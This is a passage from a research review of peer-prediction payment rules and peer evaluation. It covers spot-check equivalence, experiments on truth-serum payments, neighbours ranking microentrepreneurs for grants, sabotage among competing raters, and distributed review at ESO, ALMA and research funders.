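Take the earlier spot-check example and pay for unchecked items by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Careful raters earn 0.18 points, so each point must be worth about 5.6 to cover the effort. If everyone reports length, they earn 0.5 points, worth about 2.8. The average pay per item, after subtracting effort, is:

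| | Checked item | Unchecked item |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is careful | 16 - 1 = 15 | 1 - 1 = 0 |
| Everyone reports length | 10 | 2.8 |

Raters are better off all being careful only if the organiser checks at least 36% of the items, compared with 17% under flat payments. Gao and colleagues proved that combined schemes need at least as many checks as flat payments if the shared shortcut produces evenly spread answers. Their proof covers every rule they knew of that works without knowledge of the prior.

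CrowdGrader's scheme has the same drawback because it compares unchecked grades with those of classmates. In one example from de Alfaro and colleagues, each of 100 students grades five submissions and needs a 50% chance of being checked, so the instructor must grade 13 submissions. In the same model, giving fixed credit for unchecked work would lower the required chance to 25%, and the instructor would grade 6. They kept the comparison with classmates partly because they thought it unfair for a student's credit to depend only on who happened to be checked.

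In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues treat the size of the bonus as fixed, but with a bonus of 200 instead of 20, the organiser would need to check only one item in 60. They also add up payments item by item, although a contest that pays raters by their rank can often motivate the same effort for less money. Finally, they assume that raters who make no effort agree perfectly. If the shortcut already beats honesty when effort is free and nobody checks, it is unsurprising that peer prediction doesn't help.

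These objections to the title are fair, but the problem remains. Xu and colleagues accept that features all raters can judge with little effort are common. For example, people who rate chatbots can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true. A lecturer also can't multiply the bonus by ten when it is part of a course grade.

One proposed measure of a payment rule is its spot-check equivalence, the share of items an organiser with perfect answers would have to check to motivate raters equally well. In simulations, 50 raters each judged 50 of 500 items, with four possible answers, and earned more the more colleagues they outscored. At a moderately high level of effort, output agreement and the peer truth serum motivated raters as well as checking more than 60% of the items would. For correlated agreement, the figure was a little less than 50%. The figures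 for all the rules were much lower when effort was low, because the other raters' reports were then too noisy for useful comparison.

Output agreement did well here because the simulated raters always reported what they saw, and those who made no effort guessed independently. The figures therefore measure how well a rule detects effort when nobody colludes or uses a shared shortcut. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, the spot-check equivalence is zero.

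Peer prediction is therefore a useful addition to spot checks when the organiser can remove the shortcut or correct for it. In the length example, the organiser could apply the agreement rule separately to long and short essays. Raters who report length would then earn nothing on unchecked items, and even a few checks would make everyone better off being careful. But if everyone else is already reporting length, the organiser still has to check one item in six to make careful rating worthwhile for a single rater.

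Spot checks can also create reliable raters to compare the others with. Zarkoob and colleagues describe a scheme by Goel and Faltings that tests a small group of workers on items with known answers, then uses that group's reports on other items to judge everyone else. The scheme depends on workers using the same strategy on every task, so they must not be able to tell which items have known answers.

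## Experiments on paying people by peer comparison

The theorems about payment rules assume that raters can tell which report will earn them the most. In experiments, people sometimes find a profitable lie, and sometimes tell the truth because a researcher has assured them it pays.

### Players who learn to coordinate

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction rule. Workers from Mechanical Turk played many rounds of a simple game. As Lehmann describes it, each player received one of two signals and sent one of two reports, so a round had only four possible outcomes, and the researchers showed players what each outcome would pay. A control group earned a fixed amount per round.

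Players paid by peer prediction soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones. Players on fixed pay told the truth more often, although they gained nothing by it. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that peer prediction may have done worse partly because it has several equilibria, and proposes payments that make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium.

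Lehmann has two reservations about the experiment. Repeated rounds with visible payments made it easy for players to coordinate, which an organiser could prevent in practice. Honest reporting also took no effort, since players only had to pass on a signal. Fixed pay would probably do less well where an honest report takes work, such as reading an essay, because it gives nobody a reason to do that work.

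Other experiments have had better results. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on rare answers, as a bonus scheme for crowd work. It reports accuracy gains of up to 80%, though typical gains were smaller. Lehmann reports that Radanovic and colleagues (2016) used a version of the same rule for peer grading in a real class, and that Timko and colleagues (2023) used one to collect online workers' reports about themselves. Both teams explained only the rule's basic features, and both found small but statistically significant improvements.

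### Telling people that the truth pays

The Bayesian truth serum is harder to explain than a game with four outcomes. Prelec suggested that researchers could skip the explanation and just assure people that honest answers would earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to an old psychology technique of connecting people to a fake lie detector.

Telling people that the truth will pay often makes them more honest. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included made-up ones. People who were told that the truth would pay claimed to recognise fewer items and were better at spotting the fakes. In some of the experiments, the researchers also paid people for every item they claimed to recognise. This led people to claim many more fakes, but the effect almost disappeared when they were also told that the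 truth would pay.

Another of their experiments asked people how much of their earnings they would give away. People who had to donate gave 44%. Those who only had to name a figure said 77%, but those who were also told that honest answers would pay said 47%.

Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when students voted on whether to donate money to a public good. With real money at stake, 40% voted in favour, compared with 81% when the vote was hypothetical. The promise reduced the hypothetical figure to 66%. Warning students that people tend to exaggerate their generosity worked as well.

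Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared many incentive schemes for workers on Mechanical Turk who judged the content of websites. Most schemes had little effect, but workers were more accurate when they had a financial incentive and also had to think about how other workers would answer. Lehmann reports that the promise attached to the truth serum produced more accurate answers than a proper scoring rule. Predicting other people's answers may itself make a rater think harder, whatever the payment formula.

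Results are harder to interpret when nobody knows the truth. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed psychologists about ten questionable research practices. One group received a link to Prelec's paper and was told that the scoring rewarded truthful answers with payments to charity. This group admitted to slightly more misconduct. The increase suggests greater honesty, since few people would falsely admit to misconduct, but the survey had no record of actual behaviour to compare with the answers.

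The survey also asked how many of the psychologists who had engaged in each practice would admit it. Lehmann points out that this question presupposes some dishonesty, but the truth serum makes honesty the best strategy only if everyone else is honest.

### Separating the formula from the promise

A researcher could make the same promise and then pay by any formula, or pay everyone equally. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether the truth serum's formula works.

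Frank and colleagues (2017) came closer to separating the two. They asked people online to flip coins and roll dice, and paid them extra for reporting heads or high numbers. The researchers couldn't see any individual result, but an honest group would report heads about half the time. One group heard the promise, people in a second group also saw their truth-serum scores after each report, and a third group had neither. The promise reduced the exaggeration, and adding the scores made little further difference. But coin flips are a poor test of the formula, because it relies on people learning something about others from what they see, and everyone already knows how often a coin lands heads.

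One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments did the reverse, showing people their scores without making any promise. As the survey went on, people claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. Lehmann regards this as weak evidence that the scores themselves encourage honesty.

Better evidence comes from Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022), who tested a simpler rule called a Bayesian market. People bet for or against an asset whose value is the share of participants who bet for it. If the price is 35 cents, a bet for the asset makes money when more than 35% of the others also bet for it. A rater who has seen evidence for "yes" expects more people to say "yes", and so has a reason to bet for the asset.

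Participants in the experiment guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. They could draw a marble from the true box as a clue only if they completed an extra, unpaid task. The researchers explained the payments in full without suggesting that honesty was the best strategy. People did the most extra tasks when they were paid for correct guesses, fewer in the Bayesian market, which paid them by comparison with their peers, and fewest on flat pay. Peer comparison can therefore motivate effort even when people aren't told that honesty is the best strategy.

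Explaining a formula can also backfire. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found that giving people full information about the incentives of a widely used scoring rule led to high error rates. That rule doesn't compare people with their peers, but peer-prediction formulas are usually more complicated.

Promising to pay people by peer comparison doesn't always change their answers. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that it made no difference to how people described their health, well-being and language skills. Schoenegger (2023) found that it changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

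### Neighbours who ranked one another for grants

A field experiment in India tested these payments on people who had a stake in the outcome. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked whether owners of very small businesses could predict which of their neighbours would make the best use of a grant.

The study covered 1,345 business owners in Amravati, a city in Maharashtra, including tailors, grocers and hairdressers. Each business had no more than $1,000 in capital and no permanent paid employees. The researchers put the owners into 274 groups of about five near neighbours. Everyone ranked the members of their group, including themselves, by how much a $100 grant would increase their monthly profits. They also ranked one another on other traits, such as income, current wealth and working hours.

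A random third of the participants then received the grant. The researchers could estimate its effect on earnings by comparing people who did and didn't receive it but whose neighbours had ranked them similarly.

The rankings predicted returns well. According to the study's online appendix (2021), the average grant raised monthly household income by 9.4% of the grant's value and business profits by 11.4%. For people whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third, the figures were 30.2% and 24.2%. In their 2020 working paper, Hussam, Rigol and Roth could not rule out that the middle and bottom thirds gained nothing.

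When the researchers averaged four neighbours' rankings on a five-step scale, each step up was associated with an extra 673 rupees of monthly profit from the grant, compared with 91 rupees when they used only one neighbour's ranking.

A lender could instead choose people by facts such as their education, working hours and existing income. The published paper originally concluded that such facts were about as informative as the rankings. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the analysis, confirmed the main results and found a coding error in this comparison. The corrected returns for the top third under each method are:

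| Basis for choosing the top third | Monthly return in income | Monthly return in profits |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' rankings | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| Observable facts | 40.3% | 25.8% |
| Both | 46.7% | 37.8% |

A lender who can use only one source would therefore do better with the observable facts than with the rankings. Adding the rankings to the facts still helps, although the improvement for income was not statistically significant. Summaries for general readers present the rankings more favorably. VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019) describes them as far better than business characteristics, and J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* gives the uncorrected return for observable facts, 13.6%.

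Masetto and Ubfal also found that the rankings clearly separated the top third from the middle third among men but not among women. Women made up only 40% of the people ranked, so part of this difference may come from having less data on women.

### What happened when grants depended on the rankings

Half the groups heard that their rankings would help decide who received the grants, and the other half heard that the rankings were only for research. J-PAL reports that accuracy was 30% to 34% lower when grants were at stake. People moved their relatives and close friends up the list.

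Participants did this for only a slightly better chance of winning a grant. A lottery decided who won, and everyone started with 20 tickets. The person a group ranked highest in a round received one extra ticket, though the researchers didn't tell participants the number. In a group of five with one grant, an extra ticket raises a person's chance of winning from 20% to 20.8%.

The researchers tried two remedies, separately and together. One was to let group members see one another's rankings after each question. The other was to pay people under the robust truth serum, Witkowski and Parkes's rule for small groups. The rule requires predictions, so each person divided 20 coins among the possible rankings to show how they expected others to rank a neighbour. The researchers told them that honest people would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage, but did not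 explain the formula.

Hussam and colleagues measured accuracy by how many percentiles a person's true position rose for each percentile they rose in their peers' rankings. When people ranked others privately, without payment and with nothing at stake, the figure was 0.14. Payments and public reporting each roughly doubled it, but combining them did not clearly raise it further.

With grants at stake, public reporting had no clear effect. People may have felt pressure to be honest in front of the group, but also to support a relative who was watching. Payments raised accuracy by 0.14, more than doubling it and making up for nearly all the distortion. The standard error was 0.07, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.28. Neither public reporting nor payments made people more accurate about themselves.

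This is the strongest evidence that peer-prediction payments can counter favouritism, but it has two gaps. The first is that the researchers collected the predictions about grants before mentioning any stakes, because they expected that they would otherwise have too little data to detect an effect. They therefore tested stakes and payments on rankings of things such as income and assets, which they compared with people's own answers in an earlier survey. Nobody has shown that payments would protect the predictions about grants, which a lender needs most. The working paper estimates that if stakes also reduced the accuracy of those predictions by a third, the top group's monthly return would fall from 26% to 17.3%.

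The second gap is that people heard the promise but no explanation of the formula, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. They did receive a payment after each question, and could have learned from that. The promise also seems to have been true. *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016), an earlier field study, found evidence that people maximised their expected reward under this rule by answering honestly.

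The payments for the question about grants cost only about 17,000 rupees, or roughly 40 rupees per grant awarded. A cheaper aid was to ask people to name the members of their group who would give the most accurate answers. Those they named were about 50% more accurate than the average member.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasts of events that are decades away, or of the effects of policies that a government may never adopt. The organiser divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. This is output agreement between groups, but a group's median is usually more accurate than a single forecast. If forecasters expect the other group's median to be close to the truth, their best strategy is to try to predict the truth.

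In the first test, 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks under one of three forms of payment. One group had no incentive to be accurate, a second earned more for being close to the actual outcome, and a third earned more for being close to the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent records. Both incentives made forecasts significantly more accurate. The group judged against superforecasters did slightly worse than the group judged against outcomes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The superforecaster group also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the outcome group.

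Lehmann notes that this wasn't quite reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters were a separate group whose pay depended on real outcomes. Participants probably assumed that the superforecasters were close to the truth. Two ordinary groups that predict each other might trust each other's forecasts less, and experienced forecasters might be better at colluding.

In the second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and each team tried to predict the other's estimates. Their estimates were fairly similar and showed large differences between policies. But the teams were paid for similarity, and nobody could check the estimates against what would have happened under each policy.

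Atanasov and colleagues (2023) used a related method to identify good forecasters in tournaments before all the questions were settled. They scored forecasts on settled questions against the outcomes, and forecasts on open questions against the crowd's combined forecast. On data from two past tournaments, this predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than their record on settled questions alone, though the advantage shrank as more questions were settled. The result shows that the scores can identify skill, but not whether they would make forecasters more honest, because these forecasters were not paid based on the crowd's forecast.

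### Whether the payments measure quality

An organiser may also want to use the payments as grades or to decide whom to hire again. This works only if good raters reliably earn more than poor ones, not just on average.

Suppose good and bad essays are equally common, and students earn one point for each grade that matches a careful classmate's. A careful student who is right 80% of the time matches 68% of the time, and a guesser matches 50% of the time. If each grades five essays, the careful student earns more only 61% of the time. They tie 21% of the time, and the guesser earns more 18% of the time.

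Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, say that a peer-prediction rule has measurement integrity if the payments raters actually receive reflect the quality of their reports. They tested such rules on simulated classes and on real peer grades, and found that most did poorly in the form their designers had proposed. The rules that measured quality best were also very easy to exploit with strategic reports.

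Payment rules that resist strategic grading can be worse at measuring how well students grade. Paying students by how close they are to the average grade uses every grade and shows who is far off, but it also rewards a student who gives every essay the usual grade. Rules that prevent this often add random variation to the payments. For example, the determinant rule has one of the strongest guarantees of honesty, but its payments vary greatly when two raters share only a few items. Burrell and Schoenebeck found that adding a realistic statistical model of how students grade could sometimes improve both measurement and resistance to strategy.

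Peer scoring did somewhat better on forecasting data. Wang and colleagues (2021) used five peer-based scoring methods, including correlated agreement and the determinant rule, to rank forecasters in old data sets. Combining the forecasts of only the top 10% under each method slightly improved accuracy in many of the data sets, and all five methods did about equally well. So even noisy scores can help identify skilled people when the record is long and the forecasts are honest.

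Scores on a single question can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the Bayesian truth serum to score experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices. Experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25% received a high score, as did those who expected a rise of 51% or more, but those who expected 26% to 50% received a negative score. Whatever happened to prices, the middle forecast would be closer to the actual change than at least one of the other two.

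### How strong the evidence is

Lehmann's review concludes that nobody can yet recommend peer-prediction rules for use in science, policy or business. Few of the rules have any experimental support, and much of that support concerns the promise made to workers rather than the formula used to score them. Many papers claim to test a rule on real people but only apply its formula to answers collected under some other form of payment. This can show whether the formula scores good answers highly, but not whether paying people by it would have changed their answers.

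Lehmann expects the rules to work best where each person reports one simple impression, as in labelling data or describing a drug's side effects. Most of the theory assumes that people start with the same beliefs and each receive a single signal, which is much less realistic for experts who forecast complex events. In the review, Lehmann calls for large trials of rules that people can understand, such as the simple bets in a Bayesian market.

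## Sabotage and favouritism when raters compete with those they rate

When grants depended on their rankings, the business owners in Amravati moved friends and relatives up the list. Raters competing for the same prize may also want to move their rivals down.

An example adapted from Olckers and Walsh shows why. Amy, Bob and Cal compete for one prize. They nominate whoever they think deserves it, other than themselves. The person with the most nominations wins, and a draw settles ties. Amy nominates both Bob and Cal, and Bob nominates Cal. Cal thinks Bob deserves the prize most, but the result depends on what Cal does:

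| Cal nominates | Votes for Amy | Votes for Bob | Votes for Cal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob (honest) | 0 | 2 | 2 | Bob or Cal, by a draw |
| Amy | 1 | 1 | 2 | Cal |
| Nobody | 0 | 1 | 2 | Cal |

Cal raises his chance of winning from 50% to 100% by withdrawing his vote for Bob. Bob can do the same to Cal. If both nominate nobody, they tie with one vote each, so neither is better off than if both had been honest, and the organiser loses two of the four nominations. If they both hide what they are doing by nominating Amy, she wins with two votes, although none of the three thought she should.

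### Sabotage in the laboratory

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested whether people give in to this temptation. The 2007 version describes an experiment in which 160 students, in groups of eight, spent 30 minutes completing form letters, printing them and addressing the envelopes by hand. The students then went round the room, counted one another's envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each person on a scale from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier later judged all the envelopes independently.

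Some students simply earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 bonus for the highest output in the room. In some of these sessions only a supervisor's assessment counted towards pay and the bonus, and in others the seven colleagues' assessments counted too. The average results per student were:

| | No bonus | Bonus, supervisor decides | Bonus, colleagues' ratings count |
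|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes produced | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Output adjusted for quality, according to the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Output adjusted for quality, according to colleagues | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

When colleagues' ratings counted towards the bonus, students valued one another's work 21% lower than the letter carrier did. They also valued it 8% lower when there was a bonus but their ratings could not affect it, though this gap could be due to chance. Carpenter and colleagues suggest the 8% gap was an emotional reaction to competition. If so, some sabotage would continue even under a rule that removed the motive for it.

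A purely selfish student would have reported that everyone else had produced nothing, but only nine of the roughly 280 counts in these sessions were zero. Students marked down quality more often than they miscounted, probably because a low mark for handwriting is easier to defend. Those who miscounted tended to do so when rating people who had produced more than they had. If a rival was four envelopes ahead, a student would typically report a lead of about three.

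The threat of sabotage also discouraged work. Students produced 2.5 fewer envelopes when colleagues' ratings counted than when only the supervisor decided. They also produced fewer than students who had no bonus to compete for. Only 60% of them expected their colleagues to report their output correctly, and differences in this expectation could explain the fall in quality-adjusted output. However, students answered that question at the end of the session, so some may have been making excuses for a poor performance. The published article, which had 224 participants according to Olckers and Walsh, reached the same conclusions.

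Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that people sabotaged one another more when the pay gap between winners and losers was larger. People did it less when the researchers called it "sabotage".

Sabotage can also reduce the quality of what gets selected. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) had 144 participants create pictures and review one another's work for exhibitions. When the winners shared a prize, participants scored their direct competitors lower than other people. When every winner received the same prize, with no limit on the number of winners, they scored both groups about the same. Competition made the art more varied but led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that more pictures were rejected without any improvement in the quality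 of those exhibited.

Whom raters sabotage can depend on whom they compete with. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues (2018) in which two men and two women counted one another's completed tasks, and the top two earned more. When a quota guaranteed at least one woman the higher pay, women became more likely to under-report other women's work, while men treated both sexes alike.

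### Promotions in a Chinese firm

People might behave better towards colleagues they see every day than towards strangers in a laboratory. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (Huang, Shum and colleagues, 2019) examined 7,778 ratings from a professional services firm in China. Between 2010 and 2014, the firm's 153 employees rated everyone in their own department, including themselves, from 0 to 10.

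To qualify for promotion, an employee needed ratings in the top half for their rank and department, and had to meet objective requirements such as attendance, academic qualifications and years of service. The researchers used the objective requirements to identify serious competitors. If raters were honest, an employee who met these requirements should have gained about as much respect from colleagues of the same rank, who were competing for the same promotions, as from everyone else.

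The researchers estimated how ratings changed with the rater's rank and the employee's status, allowing for lasting differences between employees. The table shows the estimates in points, relative to a rating of an unqualified employee by someone of a different rank:

| | Employee has not met the requirements | Employee has met them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater of a different rank | 0 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
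| Rater of the same rank | +0.44 | +0.11 | -0.33 |

Meeting the requirements for promotion therefore raised an employee's ratings from other ranks and lowered those from competitors. But competitors rated qualified employees only 0.06 points lower than other people did. Most of the distortion came from the generous ratings they gave to people who were not yet qualified. These ratings did little to hurt the raters' own chances, and because the firm compared employees with one another, they made the stronger rivals look worse. Friendship could explain why people favour colleagues of their own rank, but not why they stop when a colleague qualifies for promotion.

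Employees were also generous to themselves. If the firm had used only an employee's own ratings of everyone in the department, that employee would have risen by 6.5 percentile points on average. In the researchers' simulation, this raised the average chance of promotion by 4 percentage points, from about 56%.

The damage to the firm's decisions seems to have been limited. When the researchers removed all ratings by colleagues of the same rank, the average chance of promotion hardly changed. Individual chances typically moved by about 7 percentage points, but gains and losses can cancel out in the average. Nearly half the employees' chances did not change. Ratings from other ranks dominated the overall score, with which they had a correlation of 0.98. In peer grading and peer selection, all the raters may be competitors, so there may be no disinterested majority to outweigh biased ratings.

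### Detecting strategic rankings

Huang and colleagues could look for bias because the firm had an objective record of who had qualified for promotion. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2021) presents a test for organisers who have only the rankings and a list of who wrote what. The test checks whether people's rankings help their own work more than chance would explain.

Suppose Dina ranks four essays, and the organiser gives 3 points to her first choice, then 2, 1 and 0. Other graders have given Dina's own essay 19 points, and the essays she ranks have 18, 17, 12 and 10. Ties count against her. If she honestly ranks the essays in that order, the top two finish with 21 and 19 points, and she comes third. If she instead ranks the 17-point essay third and the 18-point essay last, both finish with 18 points and she comes first. Ranking at random would give her an average position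 of 2.25, so the dishonest ranking gains her 1.25 places compared with a random one, and the honest ranking loses her 0.75.

One ranking proves little, because an honest one can also help its author by luck. The test therefore has three steps:

1. Add up these gains and losses for all the raters.
2. Shuffle the authors' names many times, so that each rater is paired with a piece of work that they did not rank, and calculate the total again each time.
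3. Conclude that people are ranking strategically if the real total shows more benefit than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

If everyone is honest, Dina's ranking should help her own essay no more than it helps someone else's. The organiser can check this without knowing which essays are good or how often raters make mistakes. But the comparison can be unfair if people's honest opinions are related to their own work. A researcher who sincerely dislikes a rival method will look strategic if the proposals that use it are the closest competitors to their own.

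The test can detect strategic ranking in a group, but a total can't identify who is responsible. It also detects only manipulation that helps the person doing it. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment in which Stelmakh and colleagues encouraged 55 students to manipulate their rankings of four peers. Many reversed their honest rankings, which did not help them and, for a student near the bottom, could backfire by helping the closest rivals. The best strategy was to put the closest competitors last and the most distant ones first. With some prompting, most students learned to do this after a few practice rounds against computer players that ranked honestly.

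Favouritism is harder to detect because the benefit goes to someone other than the rater. Olckers and Walsh mention academic reviewers who trade favourable reviews, sometimes in rings where each person helps the next. A test based only on the rater's own work will miss these deals unless the organiser knows who is connected to whom.

People also favour friends and relatives when they are not competing for a prize themselves. Olckers and Walsh cite studies in which village chiefs were more likely to give food subsidies to family members, and local loan committees favoured people they knew. They add that local decisions can still be better than those of a distant committee, which may cost more and know less about the applicants.

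### Sharing out telescope time

Astronomers have run some of the largest real-world tests of competitive peer review. A committee normally decides who can use a large telescope, and each member may have to read dozens of proposals. In *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009), Merrifield and Saari proposed that applicants review one another's proposals instead, an arrangement now called distributed peer review.

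For each proposal they submit, applicants must rank a fixed number of others, which discourages them from submitting many. The organiser combines the rankings into one list, then compares each applicant's ranking with the order of the same proposals on that list. Applicants whose rankings match well are rewarded with a higher place for their own proposal.

The reward gives applicants a reason not to mark down strong rivals. An applicant who ranks ten proposals can overtake at most those ten by lying, so a reward worth several places can outweigh the gain. The reward also gives careless reviewers a reason to read the proposals.

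The main objection to rewarding raters for matching the consensus is that it encourages conformity. Suppose three reviewers in ten think a bold proposal is the best they have seen, and the other seven think it is the worst. If the three know that most people dislike it, they will match the consensus better by ranking it last. If they do, the proposal comes last on every list, and the organiser never learns that anyone admired it. Olckers and Walsh similarly point out that raters who expect the consensus to be biased have a reason to share the bias.

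This may worsen an existing problem. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* (2026) cites research suggesting that ordinary academic review already rewards people for following prevailing assumptions, which may slow scientific progress.

*Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial at the European Southern Observatory in which 172 applicants reviewed eight proposals each, alongside the observatory's usual committee. The applicants' reviews had no effect on who received telescope time, so they had nothing to gain by lying. The researchers repeatedly drew two separate groups of three reviewers for each proposal and compared their verdicts. When one group placed a proposal in the top quarter, the other did so about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Committee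 members agreed about as often before they met to discuss the proposals.

Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (2025) report that ESO now uses the method for real decisions, mainly on proposals for less than 16 hours of observing, which make up about half of all proposals but only 20% of the allocated time. Applicants rated 68% of students' comments as mostly or fully useful, compared with 64% of professional astronomers' comments.

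### ALMA's comparison with panels

The largest comparison comes from the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of radio telescopes in Chile. By 2019, ALMA needed 158 panel members, who typically each had about 100 proposals to assess. It switched to distributed review for most proposals in 2021 and for nearly all in 2022.

Each team that submits a proposal to ALMA names one member as a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals without discussing them. If the reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. ALMA combines the ten rankings each proposal receives into a final list.

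Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared the two systems using over 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews from 2011 to 2025. Broad patterns in the rankings were similar. Under both systems, proposals led by North American and European astronomers ranked above average, and those from first-time applicants below average. The top 15% of proposals covered about 87% of the submitted scientific topics in both periods.

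Under distributed review, proposals from East Asia did better from the second year onwards, and the most experienced applicants lost much of their advantage. But panels could originally see who had written a proposal, and distributed reviewers cannot. The experienced applicants' advantage began to shrink in 2019, when ALMA still used panels but had stopped showing them who led each team. Hidden names therefore seem a better explanation than the new review system, though the data can't fully separate the two.

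Reviewers disagreed widely under both systems. About 26% of proposals in distributed review received both the best and the worst possible rank from different people. The researchers also looked at how often two reviewers put the same pair of proposals in the same order:

| | Agreement on the order of a pair |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 50% |
| Distributed review | 56% to 57% |
| Panels before discussion | 56% to 57% |
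| Panels after discussion | 63% to 71% |

If every pair had a correct order and reviewers erred independently, 56.5% agreement would mean that each reviewer ordered about 68% of pairs correctly. With reviewers like these, Merrifield and Saari's bonus would depend heavily on luck, because an honest, careful reviewer could easily differ from the consensus on ten proposals. The panels' discussions made members agree more, but this doesn't show that their decisions improved.

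In the 2025 round, 228 volunteers judged other reviewers' written comments and rated 54% of the reviews as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. Because each proposal gets ten reviews, an applicant has about a 65% chance of receiving at least one low-quality review (1 - 0.9¹⁰). Carpenter and Corvillón suggest that compulsory reviewing may be partly to blame, since some reviewers would otherwise have declined.

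The study's four research questions covered ranking patterns, scientific variety, disagreement and review quality, but not sabotage. Reviewers disagreed about as much as panel members do, which is weak evidence against widespread sabotage, since disagreement would probably have been higher if many reviewers had ranked the best proposals last. A small amount of sabotage could still go unnoticed.

ALMA's applicants also have little to gain from sabotage. In a single list of about 1,650 proposals, a reviewer who ranks ten can overtake at most ten others by lying. This helps only if the reviewer's own proposal was within ten places of the cutoff, which is true of about 0.6% of proposals. ALMA now adjusts the rankings within five scientific categories, so the pools are smaller and the possible gain is somewhat larger, but still far less than in a room of eight students where each person rated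 every rival.

### Trials with research grants

Research funders have begun to follow the astronomers in having applicants review one another's proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, used both this method and panel review on 140 proposals in the humanities and cultural studies. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports that 323 applicants each reviewed four or five proposals, while the foundation's staff drew up a separate shortlist for a panel of eight.

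The applicants' scores selected ten proposals and the panel selected eleven, but only three were the same. Random choices would have overlapped by 0.8 proposals on average, so the applicants and the panel agreed somewhat about quality, but not much. The Research on Research Institute's summary of the trial, *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, adds that eight of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's final stage.

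The applicants' own choices were also unstable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, only 5.5 of the ten winners won again on average. Differences between reviewers accounted for 20% of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals for only 9%. Correcting for strict and generous reviewers, as Piech and colleagues did for student grades, might remove some of the variation between reviewers.

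Tom Stafford, a member of the research team, argues in *Distributed Peer Review* that no number of extra reviews would produce a stable ranking, perhaps because reviewers apply different standards. This seems too strong, since the average score from a large enough random sample of reviewers should settle even if they value different things. But the number needed could easily exceed the number of suitable reviewers.

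RoRI reports that the average person spent about 60% less time reviewing under distributed review than under the panel system, although each proposal received at least three times as much attention in total. Among applicants who won funding, 83% were positive about taking part in such a scheme again, compared with 60% of unsuccessful applicants.

UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, tried the method on fellowships for the social science of AI. RoRI reports that this more than halved review time and increased reviewer participation, and that the funder plans to use the method more widely.

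The Volkswagen team found no evidence of strategic scoring, and some reviewers gave rival proposals the highest possible scores. Stafford notes that applicants could in theory have gained by cheating, but he thinks most of them acted in good faith, and none knew how to adjust their scores to their own advantage without being caught. They may learn how if funders use the same scheme every year. The students in Stelmakh and colleagues' experiment needed only a few practice rounds and some prompting to learn which rivals to mark down.

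## Selection rules a participant cannot turn to their own advantage

An organiser can remove the motive for sabotage by using an impartial selection rule, under which participants cannot change their own chance of winning by changing what they report. Cal could then nominate Bob for the prize without reducing his own chance of winning.

Impartial rules are easy to find if quality doesn't matter. A lottery is impartial, and so is giving the prize to the same person every year. It is harder to find an impartial rule that tends to pick people whom others rate highly.

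Impartiality also gives people who care only about winning no reason to be careful, because their chance is the same whether they read every proposal or report nonsense. Olckers and Walsh point out that this indifference can lead to poor results. An organiser who needs careful judgements therefore has to add payments or spot checks. The reward can't be a better chance of winning. Merrifield and Saari's bonus for telescope applicants moves accurate reviewers' own proposals up the list, so the rule is no longer impartial.

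### Why the rule has to involve chance

Suppose there is one prize and everyone nominates exactly one other person. Holzman and Moulin (2013), whose theorem Olckers and Walsh describe, proved that no impartial rule can meet two seemingly modest requirements without using chance: a person whom everyone else nominates must win, and nobody can win without a nomination.

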